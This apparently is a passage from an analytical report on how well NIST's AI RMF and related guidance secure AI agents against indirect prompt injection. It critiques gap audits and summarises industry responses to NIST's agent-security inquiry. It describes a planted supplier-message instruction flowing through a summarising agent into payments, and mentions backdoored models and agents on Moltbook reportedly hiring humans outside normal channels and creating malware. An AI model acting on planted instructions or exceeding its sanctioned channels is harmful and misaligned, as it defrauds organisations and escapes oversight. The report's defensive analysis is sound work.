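Even a direct count would be hard to interpret, because NIST lets organisations choose which subcategories to apply. A company that has only made an inventory of its AI systems and one that attacks its own agent every month could both truthfully say they use the framework. It would be more useful to ask about particular outcomes, such as whether anyone has planted instructions in a test copy of the agent during the past year. One question in the ISACA poll comes close, with 43% of respondents reporting high confidence in their organisation's ability to investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 27% reporting little or none (ISACA, 2026). But an organisation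 can easily be overconfident before it has had an incident. The hotel, for example, might have been confident before it found that its logs went back only 14 days.

### An audit that found 69% "unaddressed"

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. This figure is not the share of known attacks that the framework misses.

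Five researchers reviewed NIST's AI RMF (with its Playbook), a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and a European checklist for trustworthy AI line by line. They found 136 "security concerns", meaning recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. Of these, 78 were in the NIST material. The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and used both ratings to assign it one of four risk levels. Four industry experts each spent about an hour checking a subset, mostly the concerns with the highest ratings. A concern passed if at least three experts accepted it.

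The gap score for each document is:

(concerns at the two highest risk levels ÷ all concerns) × 100

"Unaddressed" therefore means "high-risk" here. The researchers didn't check which attacks from a list the framework deals with. The formula can also lower a document's gap when auditors find more flaws in it. If they find ten serious flaws and nothing else, the gap is 100%. If they then find 90 trivial flaws as well, the gap falls to 10%.

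The figures are also inconsistent. A gap of 69.23% corresponds to 54 of the 78 concerns, but the detailed results list 19 concerns at the highest level and 30 at the next, for a total of 49, or 63%. The discussion gives the gap as 56.41%, or 44 of 78. Madhavan and colleagues kept 69.23% in the abstract of their July 2025 revision.

A deeper problem is that the audit treats a list of outcomes as a list of controls. The researchers objected, for example, that the NIST material doesn't define "acceptable limits" or say how often "regular tracking" should happen. In a control catalogue, a missing number is a defect unless someone fills it in, because an auditor can't check a limit that doesn't exist. In the AI RMF, NIST deliberately leaves such numbers to the organisation. The manufacturer's limit of $25,000 per attack would be ruinously high for a florist and needlessly strict for a large bank.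 A company can resolve this concern by setting its own limit, but the framework's score stays the same.

Madhavan and colleagues also assumed that organisations apply each document on its own, but NIST refers readers of the AI RMF to the Cybersecurity Framework for help with security. They finished the audit in May 2024, two months before NIST published the Generative AI Profile, which warns about indirect prompt injection.

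Some of this criticism has a fair answer. The audit doesn't suggest that the three documents fail at their original purpose, only that many organisations use them as security guides and assume that compliance protects them. For those organisations, it is a useful warning. Of the 78 concerns in the NIST material, the largest group, 32, involves processes that NIST leaves under-defined, such as how to retire a third-party model. It is reasonable to conclude from this, without relying on the 69% figure, that a company with only the AI RMF and its Playbook would have to make all those decisions itself.

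### Newer gap studies

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks on 193 threats to multi-agent systems, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance and 3 for a direct and specific remedy. The AI RMF scored at least 2 on 48.7% of the threats, MITRE ATLAS on 52.8%, and OWASP's guidance on agents, which ranked first, on 65.3%. Even OWASP's guidance offered a direct and specific remedy for only 14.5% of the threats.

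The ranking is plausible, since OWASP wrote its guidance for agents and NIST wrote the AI RMF for AI in general. The percentages are less trustworthy because of how the list of threats was produced. A generative AI model produced about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of agent systems, and one certified professional did the initial review. The prompts also told the model to explain how each threat differed from those already covered in NIST publications, including the AI RMF. This makes sense for finding new threats, but it biases the comparison against NIST by favoring threats that NIST had not covered.

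The total is also a poor measure of how well a framework covers planted instructions. Only seven of the 193 threats are in the injection category, compared with 34 in data leakage and 34 in non-determinism (a model's tendency to respond differently to the same input). A framework could score zero on injection and lose less than four percentage points. NIST's Generative AI Profile mentions indirect prompt injection and its AI RMF doesn't, yet the Profile ranks lower. A company that chose its guidance by this ranking could overlook the NIST document more relevant to its e-mail assistant.

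Other reviews from 2026 reach similar conclusions without scores. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI RMF provides a vocabulary for managing risk but lacks operational detail for agents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) states that the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act contain no references to agents or autonomous AI systems. This is too strong, because both NIST and the EU define AI systems as operating with varying levels of autonomy. Searching for the word "agent" is also a poor test of coverage, because Measure 2.7 (security and resilience) applies to agents whether or not NIST uses the word.

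### What practitioners told NIST

NIST has itself asked where its guidance falls short. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published on 8 January, describes three classes of risk:

- attacks through data that a model meets in training or while running, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection
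- models in which someone has deliberately placed a backdoor
- models that nobody has tampered with but whose own behaviour threatens security, for example because they achieve a goal in a way its author didn't intend

Untrusted external content falls mainly in the first class. NIST's request covers agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves and mostly excludes chatbots and retrieval systems that don't act autonomously. The answers, like NIST's planned project on agent identity, may therefore be of little use for assistants like the one in the EchoLeak attack.

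*Securing AI Agent Systems*, an analysis by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) for the Technology Policy Institute, counts more than 80 substantive responses. They came from model developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; cloud and security companies; JPMorgan Chase and banking associations; trade groups; and researchers at universities including Princeton and MIT.

The most common request was for NIST to extend what it already has. Amazon, Microsoft and many others want agent-specific profiles or overlays for the AI RMF, the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53, and they oppose a separate framework for agents. Other frequent requests were for:

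- a layer of ordinary software that enforces rules outside the model
- a separate identity for each agent, with narrow credentials
- least privilege for tools and for running code
- monitoring while the agent runs, with a way to undo its actions
- human oversight that increases with the stakes
- standard methods of evaluation

The filers broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection is the top threat and that a model's own resistance isn't enough to stop it. This is consistent with the adaptive attacks that broke most published defences, and some filers cited those results.

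Many of these organisations have something to sell. Okta, which provides login systems, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities", and the coding-agent company Cognition AI argues for isolation based on virtual machines over the lighter alternative. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST adopts one company's design for agent identity, every other company will have to build around it. The trade associations' requests for more guidance are better evidence of a real gap. Groups such as USTelecom and the Information Technology Industry Council argued for voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance, so they had little reason to ask for more unless their members found the existing documents too general.

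The filings record what practitioners want, and NIST could satisfy every request without anyone knowing whether attacks had become rarer.

### When every agent passes its test

Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, questions whether better guidance for each agent would be enough. The filing was written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from advanced AI. Mallah argues that agents influence one another through messages, shared memory and shared tools, so their interaction can produce harmful behaviour even if no single agent is defective. Certifying each agent separately does not assess that interaction, so an organisation could hold valid certificates for all its agents and still have a dangerous system and a false sense of security.

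Suppose the manufacturer splits its purchasing assistant into two agents. The first can only read suppliers' messages and summarize them. A tester plants instructions in a message, finds that the agent can't send or pay anything, and approves it. The second agent prepares payments from the summaries and never reads outside text. Its tester checks that it follows the summaries accurately and approves it too. Both test results are correct, but neither test covered the connected system, in which an instruction planted in a supplier's message can pass through a summary into a payment.

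Mallah also describes dangers that can arise without an attacker planning them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the agents' interactions led, according to Mallah, to a new "religion", the hiring of humans outside normal channels, and new malware. This shows that groups of agents can do unexpected things, but it is weaker evidence about certification because it doesn't show that agents that had each passed a security test then failed together.

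The argument applies better to product certificates than to NIST's frameworks. NIST doesn't certify agents, and under Map 4 an organisation examines all the components of a system. A team that traces outside text across every link would find the route through the summary. But the team has to treat the two agents as one system, which is less likely if different departments bought them.

For planted instructions, then, a framework or certificate could already require a test of the whole chain. A standard could also require a test for unplanned coordination today, but nobody could say how to pass it because, as Mallah acknowledges, there is no validated method for predicting or detecting such coordination. Mallah puts this gap first among the research priorities.

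### Do attacks become rarer?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, concludes that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited". No published study seems to compare successful attacks at organisations that do and don't follow the AI RMF.

Such a study would be hard to do well. Companies that adopt a voluntary framework probably already cared more about security, so they might suffer fewer attacks even if the framework did nothing. Better monitoring would have the opposite effect on the results, because companies would notice more of the attacks they suffer. Suppose 1,000 companies that follow a framework suffer 20 successful attacks in a year and notice 16 of them, while 1,000 similar companies without one suffer 40 and notice only 10. The framework would have halved the number of successful attacks, but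 the companies using it would have recorded 60% more of them.

Measuring an effect on rare events also requires large samples. If 4% of companies without a framework suffered a successful attack each year and the framework reduced this to 2%, researchers would need roughly 1,100 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each company would have to report its incidents honestly. Mallah points out that organisations have good reasons not to disclose incidents voluntarily, and recommends mandatory reporting for larger deployments.

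A smaller experiment could answer part of the question much sooner. Researchers could give 60 teams the same agent to secure, randomly assign half of them to use the AI RMF, and have the same red team attack all 60 systems. Random assignment would control for the difference in motivation, and the red team would know about every successful attack. The experiment would show whether people who use the framework make better decisions about permissions than people with the same time and no framework. It couldn't test whether companies keep up their monitoring for years.

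There is good reason to think that limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from a prompt injection. But no one has tested whether following a framework makes a company more likely to impose those limits.

Older security standards don't easily fill the gap. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) draws on a systematic literature review that found that standards generally encourage organisations to use metrics but rarely propose specific ones. It also cites research showing that hardly any security metric has solid evidence for the relationship it is meant to capture. An organisation could therefore improve its score on such a metric without knowing whether it had become harder to attack.

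### Critics and defenders

Critics often begin by objecting that the AI RMF is voluntary, and *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that companies can ignore it. Wallsten and Oh Lam reply that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in practice, because courts may use a NIST standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may require companies to follow it. Colorado's original AI Act went further by recognising the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which can protect a company even if the accusations against it are true. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026.

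This reply shows that companies may have to take the framework seriously, but not that they are under pressure to be secure. A company that wants a legal defence needs records showing that it followed the framework, whereas one that must pay for the harm its agent causes has a reason to adopt whatever prevents that harm. Mallah considers clear liability, which rewards results, the most effective way to get organisations to adopt security practices.

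The complaint that the frameworks are vague is stronger. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) criticises the AI RMF and similar documents for telling organisations to assess risk without prescribing how. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rates the AI RMF as highly dependent on the person doing the assessment, so two competent assessors could reach different conclusions about the same agent. Both papers propose more precise methods, which is a reason to stress the problem, but the problem is real because a token test and a thorough one can both count as an evaluation under Measure 2.7.

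Defenders of the AI RMF can point to how NIST wrote it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls it a detailed, credible and consensus-driven resource, because NIST spent 18 months drafting it with extensive feedback from government, industry and civil society. Consensus makes a framework easier for many sectors to accept, though it may also favour wording that nobody objects to. The better defence is that a general framework can remain stable while more specific documents change with the attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends standards that are adoptable, measurable and technically grounded, and that keep up with changing threats. The AI RMF could be the general framework for such standards, but NIST has yet to finish the ones for agents, so the critics are right about what a company can use today.

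There are also many documents to read. In its request for information, NIST pointed to six of its own publications, and the filings cited others on identity, incident response and network security, as well as material from OWASP, MITRE and ISO. At two days per document, ten of them would take one employee a month to read, which would be a much greater burden for a company of five people than for a large bank. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

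A process, a control catalogue and an attack taxonomy serve different purposes, but knowing this doesn't help a small company decide where to start. The extensions that most filers requested would help if a company could use an agent overlay without first reading the AI RMF, the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53. Otherwise, the overlay will be another document to read.

A company can produce all the documents a framework requires and leave its agent as exposed as before. The November update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations in an international reporting scheme for AI developers. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched practice. The update also cites research finding that even leading companies with formal safety frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

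Defenders of documentation can answer that outsiders have nothing to check without it. Some developers now refer to safety cases, a method from aviation and nuclear engineering in which a company makes a specific claim about its system and sets out the evidence for it. Few have adopted the method, and experts disagree about whether it suits general-purpose AI. It still makes a weak claim easier to spot, if someone outside the company examines it. Mallah argues that people with no commercial interest in the system should identify its risks.

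An assessor can also check whether a document is accurate without waiting for an attack. According to the manufacturer's risk entry, any purchasing clerk on duty can switch off the assistant. The assessor can visit the purchasing department unannounced, ask the nearest clerk to do it, and time how long it takes.
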